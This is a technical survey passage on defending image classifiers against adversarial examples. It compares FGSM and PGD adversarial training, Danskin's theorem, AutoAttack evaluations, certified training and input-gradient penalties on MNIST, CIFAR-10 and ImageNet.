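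Bungert and Schmitt (2026), in *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation*, work with a version that is easier to optimise. They let the classifier return any number $u(x)$ between 0 and 1, and take $|u(x) - y|$ as the loss, with labels 0 and 1. Under attack, the average loss rises by

$$\int \Big(\max_{B_\varepsilon(x)} u - u(x)\Big)\, d\varrho_0(x) + \int \Big(u(x) - \min_{B_\varepsilon(x)} u\Big)\, d\varrho_1(x)$$

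where $B_\varepsilon(x)$ is the set of inputs within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, and $\varrho_0$ and $\varrho_1$ describe how the inputs of each class are distributed. The first integral is how far the attacker can push the output up on class 0, and the second is how far the attacker can push it down on class 1. Divided by $\varepsilon$, the sum is the adversarial total variation of the paper's title.

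The maximum and minimum make this expression hard to differentiate. A classical theorem of Danskin's justifies gradient-based training only if each input has a single worst attack, which Bungert and Schmitt consider too strong an assumption for most real problems. They replace the attacker's choice of a single worst point with a probability distribution over the points within reach. For a fixed set of distributions, the expression is linear in $u$, and its largest value over all possible distributions equals the original. Efficient algorithms for image denoising use a similar reformulation, and they suggest applying the idea to adversarial training.

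The result covers two settings. Some set of random moves always attains the maximum if $u$ is continuous and approaches zero far away, and the space's closed and bounded sets are compact. If $u$ only has to be bounded, usually no set does. In both settings, the penalty depends on the highest and lowest outputs near every input. Finding those for a deep network is as hard as finding adversarial examples, so the exact penalty requires the search that a gradient penalty would avoid.

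## Training directly on adversarial images: MNIST in 2014 and projected gradient descent in 2017

Szegedy and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, but they found each adversarial image with a slow optimisation method, which limited how much they could experiment. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues replaced that search with a single FGSM step, which was fast enough to use regularly during training. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues went back to a longer search, and most direct adversarial training since then has followed their version.

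### One-step training on MNIST

Goodfellow and colleagues minimised a weighted average of the loss on each clean image and the loss on its FGSM version:

$$\alpha\, L(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha)\, L\big(\theta,\; x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)),\; y\big)$$

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy set $\alpha$ to 0.5, so the losses on the original and adversarial images counted equally. This was their first guess, and it worked well enough that they tried no other value. They recomputed the adversarial images throughout training, always using the model's current weights.

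They mainly tested a maxout network, in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions of its inputs. They trained it on MNIST with dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting. The budget allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. That would be a very large change for a photograph, but nearly all MNIST pixels are either black or white, and people can still read the altered digits.

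Adversarial training lowered the error on clean test images from 0.94% to 0.84%. The network still made mistakes on adversarial versions of its own training images, so Goodfellow and colleagues enlarged it from 240 units per layer to 1,600. They also changed the rule for when to stop training, because the error on clean validation images had levelled off while the error on adversarial ones was still falling. Over five runs with adversarial training, the larger network averaged 0.78% error on clean images. Without adversarial training, it overfitted and had an error of 1.14%.

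The effect under attack was much bigger, with the error rate on FGSM images falling from 89.4% to 17.9%. The new network misclassified 19.6% of the adversarial images made for the original network, while the original misclassified 40.9% of those made for the new one. The new network's average confidence on the adversarial images it misclassified was still high, at 81.4%.

Training on random noise instead of adversarial images made little difference. The error under FGSM was still 86.2% after training with 0.25 randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, and 90.4% after training with a random change to each pixel of between −0.25 and 0.25.

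Goodfellow and colleagues described their method both as training on hard examples and as a regulariser. FGSM finds a noisy version of an image that the network is likely to get wrong, whereas random noise mostly produces easy ones. The method also reduced overfitting on clean images beyond what dropout had achieved. The first-order calculation in the previous section connects the two descriptions, since at small budgets the loss on the hard example is the clean loss plus a gradient penalty. This experiment used a budget of 0.25, which is too large for that calculation to be more than a rough guide.

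An important weakness of the results under attack is that the test used the same attack as the training. Mądry and colleagues later found that one-step training with a budget of 8/255 left a CIFAR-10 network with 0% accuracy under PGD.

### The min-max problem and one training step

Mądry and colleagues began with the goal, the min-max objective from the first section, rather than with a particular attack. Problems of this form go back to Abraham Wald's work in statistics from 1939 onwards. Write $\phi$ for the inner maximum, the worst-case loss on one image:

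$$\phi(\theta) = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

This objective is attractive because a small value of $\phi$ rules out every allowed attack, including ones nobody has invented. With cross-entropy, if $\phi$ is below 0.69, the correct class has more than 50% probability everywhere within the budget, so no allowed change can alter the model's answer. But this holds only if $\phi$ is the true maximum loss, and training uses the loss that PGD finds, which may be lower.

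One training step for an $\ell_\infty$ budget works as follows, with pixel values from 0 to 1:

```
take a batch of images x with labels y
delta = random values between -eps and eps
delta = clip(x + delta, 0, 1) - x

repeat K times:                        # the attack; theta is fixed
    g     = gradient of L(theta, x + delta, y) with respect to x
    delta = delta + alpha * sign(g)
    delta = clip(delta, -eps, eps)     # back within the budget
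    delta = clip(x + delta, 0, 1) - x  # back to valid pixels

h     = gradient of the average L(theta, x + delta, y)
        with respect to theta          # delta is fixed
theta = theta - learning_rate * h
```

The next batch goes through the same steps with the new weights. For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 attack steps of 0.01 each and a budget of 0.3. They saw no benefit in trying several random starts per image, because training goes through the dataset many times and each image gets a new start on each pass.

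Many later methods keep this structure but change parts of it. Zhao and colleagues describe variants that start the attack from the perturbation found for the previous batch, or from the last one found for the same image, instead of from random values.

### The cost of the attack steps

Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass through the network for each batch. Each attack step adds another forward and backward pass, so training with $K$ attack steps takes about $K + 1$ times as much computation, or 8 times for $K = 7$. *Fast is better than free* (2020) counts only the attack steps and so gives the slowdown as $K$ times.

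In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) reported that a large residual network took 780 minutes (13 hours) to train on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training and 5,418 minutes (almost four days) with seven-step PGD, about seven times as long. Two earlier groups had used 53 and 128 graphics processors for adversarial training on ImageNet, a dataset of much larger photographs.

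Shafahi and colleagues reduced the computation needed for adversarial training by using a single backward pass to compute the gradients for both the weights and the image, then updating the weights and the perturbation together. An image needs several perturbation updates to become a strong adversarial example, so the method trains on each batch $m$ times in a row and divides the number of passes over the dataset by $m$.

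With $m = 8$, training took 785 minutes, and the network's accuracy under 20-step PGD was 46.8%, compared with 45.8% for the network trained with seven-step PGD. But Croce and Hein, using AutoAttack, a stronger test, measured 41.5% robust accuracy for Shafahi and colleagues' network and 44.0% for Mądry and colleagues' network.

### Why training can use the gradient at the worst point

The weight update treats $\delta$ as a constant, although different weights would have led the attack to a different $\delta$. Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, shows when this is legitimate. If exactly one perturbation $\delta^*$ gives the highest loss, and the loss is smooth enough, then

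$$\nabla \phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x + \delta^*, y)$$

A toy problem shows why the slope of the worst-case loss can be computed with the attack held fixed. Let the model have one weight $\theta$ between −1 and 1, let the attacker choose a number $\delta$ between −1 and 1, and let the loss be $\theta\delta - \delta^2/2$. The attacker's best choice is $\delta = \theta$, which makes the worst-case loss $\theta^2/2$, with slope $\theta$. If we hold $\delta$ fixed at that choice and differentiate the original loss with respect to $\theta$, the slope is $\delta$, which also equals $\theta$. The loss is flat in $\delta$ at its maximum, so the attacker's reaction to a small change in the weight does not affect the slope.

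Real networks violate the theorem's conditions in several ways. For example, the common ReLU activation has a kink where its derivative jumps, so the loss is not smooth everywhere. Mądry and colleagues argued that this hardly matters in practice, because the kinks make up a vanishingly small share of the possible values and training is very unlikely to land on one.

A more serious problem arises when several perturbations are equally bad. Mądry and colleagues stated, as a corollary of Danskin's theorem, that a small step against the gradient at any one of the worst perturbations still lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues showed that this is false in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023). Their counterexample, which Cevher also presents in *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, is the loss $\theta\delta$ with $\delta$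 between −1 and 1. The worst-case loss is $|\theta|$, and at $\theta = 0$ every $\delta$ is equally bad. If the attack returns $\delta = 1$, the gradient is 1 and training lowers $\theta$ below zero, which raises $|\theta|$.

In that example $\theta = 0$ was already the best weight, but a gradient step can also raise the worst-case loss when improvement is possible. Suppose a model has two weights, and two perturbations of an image tie for the highest loss, with gradients $(3, 1)$ and $(-1, 1)$ with respect to the weights. A small step of $-t\,(3, 1)$ lowers the first loss by $10t$ but raises the second by $2t$, so the worst-case loss rises. Lowering only the second weight by $t$ would reduce both losses by $t$.

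Near-ties seem to be normal in practice. Cevher's slides show that PGD runs from different random starts end at clearly different perturbations of the same image, with similar losses. Latorre and colleagues therefore proposed a different way to compute the update, called Danskin's Descent Direction. On CIFAR-10 it raised robustness faster early in training and was more stable. But ordinary PGD training gave better results for networks with ReLU and batch normalisation, two standard components, and Latorre and colleagues report that current theory cannot explain why. PGD training loses part of its justification because the corollary is false, but this does not mean that the method works badly.

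The theorem also assumes that the attack finds the global maximum, whereas PGD usually stops at a local one. Mądry and colleagues therefore applied the theorem to a smaller region around the local maximum, where it is the highest point. The update then lowers the worst-case loss within that region, but the loss may stay high, or even rise, at a worse perturbation elsewhere within the budget.

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) accepts that the theorem does not strictly apply, but justifies adversarial training by its results, at least against the kind of perturbation used in training. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the update can be misleading if the attack falls far short of the maximum, and notes that people usually stop the attack early. Proofs that the whole procedure succeeds exist only for much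 simpler cases. Mianjy and Arora, in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, prove how many iterations training needs, but only for two-layer networks, data that a linear classifier can separate, and a modified attack loss.

### How close PGD comes to the worst point

Since theory could not settle whether PGD finds good enough maxima, Mądry and colleagues measured the losses it reached. They ran PGD from many random starting points around the same image and found that the loss rose quickly and then levelled off at similar values. They repeated this from 100,000 starting points for five images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The final losses were tightly concentrated, with no extreme outliers, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

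The runs found many separate maxima with about the same loss. Their end points were about as far apart as random points within the perturbation budget would be, and the loss dipped along the straight line between any two of them.

Mądry and colleagues concluded that a network that resists PGD should resist any other attack that uses only gradients. They compared this with cryptography, where a system has to be secure only against attackers with limited computing power. They acknowledged that their experiment could not rule out isolated maxima with much higher loss.

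Later work showed that the agreement between runs was weaker evidence than it had seemed, because many runs of one method can reach similar losses and all fall short of the maximum. Croce and Hein attacked Mądry and colleagues' networks with 1,000 iterations of PGD with momentum, trying seven step sizes, and compared the results with their own version that adjusts its step size. The fixed-step attacks tended to level off at a lower loss than the adaptive attack reached.

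Cevher raises a different objection, that the highest cross-entropy may not be the right target. Suppose the first of three classes is correct. One perturbation gives the classes probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, so the loss is 0.92, but the model's answer is still right. Another gives 0.45, 0.55 and 0, so the loss is only 0.80, but the answer is wrong. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy would choose the first perturbation and miss the error.

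For each wrong class, Cevher's alternative searches for the perturbation that most favours that class over the correct one, then trains on the most successful of these perturbations. In the experiments Cevher presents, this avoided robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images falls as training continues even though the training loss keeps improving. However, the attack needs one search for each wrong class, or nine on CIFAR-10.

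### Network size and robust accuracy

Adversarial training also needs larger networks than ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues explain this geometrically. A simple boundary may separate two sets of points, but a robust classifier has to keep the whole box of allowed changes around each point on the correct side, which may require a much more complicated boundary.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" (2017) started with a very small convolutional network on MNIST and kept doubling its size. The smallest networks could learn to classify clean digits, but when trained against projected gradient descent (PGD) they gave the same answer for every image. On CIFAR-10, making the layers of a PGD-trained residual network ten times wider raised its accuracy on clean images from 79.4% to 87.3%, but its accuracy under 20-step PGD only from 43.7% to 45.8%.

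The final networks gave these results:

| Test images | MNIST, budget 0.3 | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with as many steps as in training (40 and 7) | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Strongest PGD tested | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD images made for a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

The strongest attack on MNIST used 100 steps and 20 random starts, and the strongest on CIFAR-10 used 20 steps. Without adversarial training, the wide CIFAR-10 network had 95.2% clean accuracy but 3.5% under 20-step PGD. Adversarial training lowered its clean accuracy by about 8 points and raised its robust accuracy by about 42. Every stronger attack still lowered the measured accuracy, so the last white-box figure was unlikely to be the true robust accuracy.

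MNIST was much easier, probably because its pixels are nearly all black or white. With a budget of 0.3, an attacker can raise a black pixel only to 0.3 and lower a white one only to 0.7, so a threshold at 0.5 restores both. The trained network worked in a very similar way. It used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer, and each of these scaled the image and cut off values below a threshold. Mądry and colleagues then tried to build these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, but PGD fooled the resulting networks on every test image. Thresholding protects only against changes up to a certain size, and accuracy on MNIST fell sharply soon after the budget passed 0.3.

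### Mixing in clean images or replacing them

Goodfellow and colleagues trained on clean and adversarial images together, whereas Mądry and colleagues replaced every clean image with an adversarial one. Replacement follows directly from the min-max objective. Minimising the worst-case loss also limits the loss on clean images. The unaltered image is within the attacker's budget, so its loss can never exceed the worst-case loss.

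The two objectives differ when the network cannot make both the clean loss and the worst-case loss small. Suppose an image has a clean loss of 0.1 and a worst-case loss of 2.0, and a weight update would change these to 0.7 and 1.5. The update improves the min-max objective, which includes only the worst-case loss. It makes the equal mixture worse, because the average of the two losses rises from 1.05 to 1.10. Mixing therefore protects clean accuracy more but does less to reduce the loss on adversarial examples.

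Adversarial training improved accuracy on clean MNIST images in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments but reduced it slightly, from 99.2% to 98.8%, in Mądry and colleagues' experiments. This is weak evidence about the effect of mixing clean and adversarial images during training, because the two groups also used different networks, attacks and perturbation budgets.

### Later attacks on these defences

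Mądry and colleagues published their code and networks and invited others to attack them. Athalye and colleagues ran the most important early test, on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. All nine had been presented as robust to white-box attacks, but none had a mathematical proof. Seven depended on gradients that were useless to an attacker, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly. The two they did not break were both forms of adversarial training.

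Their attacks worked by recovering a useful gradient. If a defence contained a step with no usable derivative, they ran that step normally on the forward pass and replaced it with a smooth approximation on the backward pass. For random defences, they averaged the gradient over many draws. One of these defences randomly resized and padded each image, and its authors had thought an attack over many random choices "computationally impossible". Averaging the gradient reduced its accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

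One of the broken defences had used adversarial training. It replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000, and then trained on adversarial examples found by an attack designed for such inputs. Its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 80%, but Athalye and colleagues lowered this to 30%, below the 47% they measured for Mądry and colleagues' network without the encoding. The encoding had made the training attack weaker, so the network had not learned to resist strong attacks.

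The claims for the second defence that held up were much weaker. It trained one network, created adversarial examples for it with a multi-step attack, and added these to the training data of a second network along with one-step examples. At a budget of 0.015, its accuracy was about 15%, compared with more than 70% for Mądry and colleagues' network. This is consistent with the view that training needs strong adversarial examples made for the network's current weights, although the two defences also differed in other ways.

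Croce and Hein's AutoAttack later lowered the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' published CIFAR-10 network from the reported 47.04% to 44.04%. This drop was small by the standards of the field, as 13 of the 49 non-random networks in the same evaluation lost more than 10 points. Several of the 49 had been reported as the most robust so far but were less robust than Mądry and colleagues' network. The best networks in the evaluation used variations on adversarial training, and those trained with additional data reached almost 60% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

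On MNIST, AutoAttack lowered the network's measured robust accuracy from 89.62% to 88.50%. Its most effective component was Square Attack, which uses no gradients and left 88.56% of the images correctly classified, while the best gradient-based component left 90.57%. A black-box attack should not beat a white-box one, so the network's gradients are probably slightly unreliable for guiding attacks. The thresholds in its first layer are a plausible cause, because the gradient is zero wherever a pixel falls below the threshold.

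### Measured robustness and certified robustness

Withstanding many attacks does not guarantee that a defence is robust. As Athalye and colleagues point out, a defender has to show that no attack can work, because an attacker needs only one that does. Even for Mądry and colleagues' network, the known figure of 44.04% is only an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, and a better attack could lower that figure again.

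Certified training deals with this by replacing the search with a calculation that covers every allowed input. One simple approach tracks ranges of values through the network. Suppose a unit computes $2x_1 - x_2$ from inputs $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 0.3$, and the attacker can change each input by up to 0.1. Its output must then be between 0.4 and 1.0. Doing the same for every later layer gives a range for each class score. If the lowest score in the correct class's range is above the highest score in every other class's range, no attack within the budget can change the answer. Training can then minimise the loss for the worst scores in these ranges, which is never less than the true worst-case loss.

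The attack used in PGD training can miss the worst point, so the loss being minimised may be lower than the true worst-case loss. Certified training may overestimate that loss, because its ranges include combinations of values that no single input could produce. These errors build up from layer to layer, so the calculation may fail to prove that a robust network is robust. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on true robust accuracy.

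Having both a lower and an upper limit can narrow the true robust accuracy to a small range. Croce and Hein's evaluation included an MNIST network that Zhang and colleagues had trained for certification, with a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at a budget of 0.3. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so the true value is between those two numbers. It was the most robust MNIST network they tested, about 5 points ahead of Mądry and colleagues'.

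In 2019 Shafahi and colleagues described most certified defences as limited to small networks, low-resolution images and small perturbations. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer, was the first to work on ImageNet. It certified 12% accuracy for $\ell_2$ changes of up to 3. Spread evenly over an ImageNet photograph, a change of 3 would shift each colour value by about 2 levels. Croce and Hein wrote in 2020 that certified defences could not yet compete with the measured robustness of adversarial training against large perturbations on datasets like CIFAR-10.

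## Penalising the input gradient: from double backpropagation to an ImageNet transformer

A penalty on the input gradient adds $\lambda\,\|\nabla_x L\|_*$ to the ordinary loss, though some versions square the norm. Training with this penalty doesn't require searching for attacks, and at small budgets it is nearly equivalent to adversarial training. At the budgets people usually test, networks trained this way were for years clearly less robust than PGD-trained ones. In 2024, one came within 5 points of PGD training on ImageNet.

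### Differentiating twice

Ordinary training needs the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights. Here the objective already contains a derivative, so training has to differentiate a second time:

1. Run the image forward through the network and compute the loss.
2. Run backward to the input to get $\nabla_x L$, and keep a record of that calculation.
3. Take the norm of $\nabla_x L$, multiply it by $\lambda$ and add it to the loss.
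4. Differentiate the total with respect to the weights. This backward pass goes through the calculations of step 2 as well as those of step 1.

The procedure is known as double backpropagation. A model with one weight is enough to see what it does. Let the prediction be $wx$ and the loss $\tfrac12(y - wx)^2$, with $x = 1$, $y = 3$ and $w = 2$. The error is 1, the input gradient is $-w(y - wx) = -2$, and its square is 4. The derivative of that square with respect to $w$ is

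$$2w(y-wx)^2 - 2w^2x(y-wx) = 4 - 8 = -4$$

so a training step on the penalty alone would raise $w$. A larger weight makes the model more sensitive to its input, but it also reduces the error, and here the second effect is bigger. The penalty is zero at $w = 3$, where the model fits perfectly, and also at $w = 0$, where it ignores the input. Only the ordinary loss separates these two solutions, which is why the penalty can't replace it.

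### From generalisation to defence

Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun introduced double backpropagation in 1991 to make networks more accurate on new data. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) lists several groups, including its own, that later reinvented the idea independently. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (2019) gives examples of its use outside classification, in image generation and in inverse problems, where a model reconstructs a signal from indirect measurements.

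After 2013, researchers began to try penalising the input gradient as a defence against adversarial examples. One early obstacle was computing the second derivative. According to *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization* (Ororbia, Kifer and Giles, 2016), earlier groups had trouble with this and used approximations, such as penalising each layer separately. The paper introduced an exact algorithm that covers many different gradient penalties.

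In *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015) derived a family of input-gradient penalties from a single robust-training framework. With maxout networks, they reported the best MNIST accuracy without data augmentation and competitive accuracy on CIFAR-10, but high accuracy on ordinary test images is weak evidence of robustness.

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested robustness more directly, across several attacks, architectures and datasets. Their penalised networks resisted adversarial examples made for all the other models. Examples made for the penalised networks fooled all the models equally well, and human subjects rated the resulting mistakes as more reasonable. Resistance to transferred examples is evidence of robustness only against black-box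 attacks.

Finlay and Oberman reviewed this work in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They called the evidence mixed and noted that no gradient penalty had yet competed with multi-step adversarial training. Seck, Loosli and Canu tried an $\ell_1$ version in *L 1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (2019) and repeated the common explanation that the penalty constrains the model only very close to the training examples. By 2019 researchers were also suspicious of any new defence based on making gradients small, because several earlier ones had turned out to mask their gradients.

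### Finite differences, and a first result on ImageNet

Finlay and Oberman tried to deal with both the cost and the suspicion. They started from a condition under which an image is safe. Let $M(x)$ be the lead of the correct class, meaning its score minus the highest other score. The model is right wherever $M$ is positive. Let $\omega(\varepsilon)$ be the largest error that a straight-line prediction of the lead can make over changes of size $\varepsilon$. Then no attack within the budget succeeds if

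$$M(x) > \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x M(x)\|_* + \omega(\varepsilon)$$

With a lead of 2, a gradient norm of 20 and a budget of 8/255, the gradient term is about 0.63, so the image is safe as long as $\omega$ is below 1.37. Dividing all the model's scores by 10 reduces the gradient norm to 2, but it also reduces the lead to 0.2, so the model is exactly as easy to fool as before. A small gradient therefore helps only if the lead stays large and $\omega$ stays small. The ordinary loss encourages a large lead, but an exact gradient penalty does nothing to keep $\omega$ small.

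Their training method avoids double backpropagation. It computes the input gradient once, scales it to a direction $d$ of length 1, and takes a short step of length $h$ along it:

$$\|\nabla_x L\|_2^2 \approx \left(\frac{L(x + hd) - L(x)}{h}\right)^2$$

Training then holds $d$ fixed and differentiates the right-hand side with respect to the weights, which takes only ordinary backpropagation. On CIFAR-10 networks this was about 50% faster than double backpropagation.

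For $\ell_\infty$ attacks the step follows the signs of the gradient, as in FGSM, but with $h = 0.01$ it changes each colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by only about a twentieth of a level. Finlay and Oberman point out that the difference between the two losses includes the error of the straight-line approximation, so reducing this difference has the added benefit of discouraging curvature. But it does so only over the length of the step, which is more than 100 times shorter than the usual budget of 8 levels.

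They compared the penalty with seven-step PGD training on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under attack is for 1,000 test images, counting the best of four attacks on each image:

| Training | Clean | 2/255 | 8/255 | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 |
| PGD, budget 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 |
| PGD, budget 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 |
| Gradient penalty, $\lambda = 1$ | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 |

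Finlay and Oberman describe adversarial training as about 5 points more robust than the gradient penalty. That fits the network trained with PGD at 2/255, but the one trained at 8/255 is almost 13 points ahead of the penalty under the larger attack, which uses the standard budget. It also loses 7 more points of clean accuracy.

The four attacks included one that uses no gradients, which is a reasonable check for gradient masking. PGD found the closest adversarial example for most images, but one of the other attacks did for a significant share. The safety condition was less useful as a check, because $\omega$ can't be computed exactly for a large network and had to be estimated by sampling. For the penalised network in the table, the estimate implied an error of at most 55.3% at 8/255, but the attacks reached 58.7%.

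On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 (a standard residual network) took 34 hours to train with the penalty on four consumer graphics cards, against 20 hours without it. Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks of size 2/255, the penalty raised top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct label is among the model's five highest-scoring classes) from 9.8% to 47.2%, while clean top-5 accuracy fell from 93.1% to 89.7%. At 8/255, the penalised network's top-5 accuracy was only 4.1%. These networks were trained with an $\ell_2$ penalty, which may have reduced their robustness to $\ell_\infty$ attacks. There was no adversarially trained ImageNet network for comparison because training one would have taken too long.

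### A transformer trained only on natural images

In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) went back to exact double backpropagation and a very simple penalty. Their main change was to the network. They used a Swin Transformer, an image classifier built from attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the image. A larger Swin Transformer, trained adversarially, held the ImageNet robustness record at the time.

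Their loss was

$$0.8\,L(\theta, x, y) + 1.2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\|_1$$

with $\varepsilon = 4/255$, the usual ImageNet budget. The network receives pixel values divided by $\sigma = 0.225$, so $\varepsilon/\sigma$ is the same budget in the network's own units. Relative to the ordinary loss, the penalty is 1.5 times as strong as the small-budget equivalence would suggest for training purely on adversarial examples.

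The adversarially trained network used three-step PGD with a budget of 4/255. Both networks started from an ordinary pretrained checkpoint and trained for 100 epochs (passes through the dataset), with the same data augmentation and other standard techniques. Robust accuracy is under AutoAttack:

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
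| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Three-step PGD | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The penalised network was trained without adversarial examples, but it reached 92% of the robust accuracy of the network adversarially trained with PGD, with slightly better clean accuracy. The gap in robust accuracy is 0.42 points at a perturbation budget of 1/255, 1.18 at 2/255 and 4.54 at 4/255. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues caution that the gaps at the smaller budgets might be larger if the PGD network had been trained for those budgets.

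They also ran 100-step PGD at budgets up to 32/255. The gap widened further but stayed below 10 points, and both networks' accuracy eventually fell to zero. A heavier penalty, with weights of 0.6 and 1.4, narrowed the gap at 4/255. Robust accuracy rose to 52.48%, but clean accuracy fell by about 1.5 points.

Training with the gradient penalty needs 5 passes through the network per batch, compared with 8 for three-step PGD training and 2 for ordinary training. The measured times were 1.85, 2.94 and 0.75 seconds per batch respectively, so the penalty took 63% as long as PGD training. Training against a one-step attack needs 4 passes, one fewer than the gradient penalty.

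One-step training should therefore take less computation than the penalty. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tried it on the same transformer, with a random start before each FGSM step. Its accuracy against ten-step PGD came within 0.8 points of the penalised network's by epoch 43 and then collapsed. At epoch 57 the network had 52% accuracy against FGSM but less than 10% against 100-step PGD. The penalised network showed no such collapse in 100 epochs.

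The result also held on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a smaller residual network. The penalty gave 77.74% clean accuracy and 39.60% under AutoAttack, compared with 69.81% and 42.05% for adversarial training. The 8-point advantage in clean accuracy may be partly because the baseline is not very strong. Mądry and colleagues' much wider network has 87.3% clean accuracy and 44.04% under AutoAttack.

In ordinary networks, the input gradient resembles noise and tends to be larger in flat areas of the image than along edges. In both robust transformers, it is strongest along the edges of objects. To test whether this pattern is only a by-product of robustness, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a network to align the gradients of its class scores with the image's edges, without penalising their size. The network reached 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack and 76.80% on clean images. This suggests that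 the gradient's direction matters as well as its size, although other versions of the edge penalty failed to produce a robust model.

### Why the penalty failed with ReLU

Earlier groups had used nearly the same penalty. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the large improvement over those results to the activation function, the nonlinear function a network applies between its layers. Older image classifiers mostly use ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise, and so has a kink at zero. Swin transformers use GELU, a smooth function of similar shape.

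They tested this on ResNet-50, which normally uses ReLU. They replaced every ReLU in a pretrained network with GELU or SiLU, another smooth function. The swap reduced accuracy to zero, so they retrained the network briefly to recover, and gave the ReLU version the same extra training. Each network then went through 50 epochs of either the gradient penalty or three-step PGD, with identical settings:

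| Activation | Penalty: clean | Penalty: AutoAttack | PGD: clean | PGD: AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

The penalty worked very badly with ReLU but came within 3 points of PGD training with a smooth activation. The choice of activation barely affected PGD training in this experiment. Xie, Tan and colleagues had found a larger benefit for PGD training in *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020), where one smooth function raised robust accuracy from 33% to 38.7%. That is still much less than the 23 points the penalty gained from a smooth activation.

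The reason lies in the second differentiation. A single ReLU unit has output $\max(0, x - b)$, where training can adjust the threshold $b$. Its slope is 1 if $x$ is above the threshold and 0 if it is below. Moving $b$ a little leaves the slope unchanged unless $b$ crosses $x$, when the slope jumps. The derivative of the slope with respect to $b$ is therefore zero almost everywhere, so the penalty's gradient provides no information for adjusting $b$. A SiLU unit's slope changes gradually, from 0.07 when $x$ is 1 below the threshold to 0.5 at the threshold and 0.93 when $x$ is 1 above it. Its derivative therefore indicates which way to move $b$ and by roughly how much.

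A ReLU network still gets some signal, because the penalty can shrink the weights that multiply each unit's output, but it loses every term that depends on the second derivative of the activation. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) had the same problem with a different penalty, meant to stop a classifier relying on misleading cues in its data. One term of that penalty vanishes almost everywhere in a ReLU classifier, so the paper uses GELU.

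A gradient penalty can work with ReLU networks. In *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017), Gulrajani and colleagues warned that gradient descent is not guaranteed to succeed when the activation is not smooth, yet they trained ReLU networks with a gradient penalty for image generation without trouble. The CIFAR-10 networks of Finlay and Oberman also used ReLU and became considerably more robust. Their penalty compares the loss at two points, so a kink between them can affect it, which may have helped a little. The penalty's strength probably matters more. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues say that the ReLU network could not handle the penalty at the strength needed to match adversarial training.

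Even smooth networks collapsed at that strength unless training started with a very low learning rate and used an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suspect that earlier attempts also failed because the size of the input gradient changes drastically early in training.

### Whether the small gradient hides adversarial examples

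A small gradient at the data point does not limit the loss elsewhere in the region the attacker can reach. For example, if the ReLU unit has a threshold of 0.51 and its output is multiplied by 100, the slope at an image at $x = 0.50$ is zero, and so is the penalty. An attacker with a budget of 0.03 can still move to 0.53 and raise the output by 2. PGD started at the image would have no gradient to follow, so the model would appear robust.

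Smooth activations rule out sharp corners in the loss, but the loss can still bend steeply within the perturbation budget. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the trained transformers' loss along the line from each clean image to an adversarial version of it. At the clean images, the penalised and adversarially trained networks had almost the same gradient size and curvature. Further along the line, both quantities grew faster in the penalised network. Its loss was lower than the adversarially trained network's very close to the clean image and higher beyond that.

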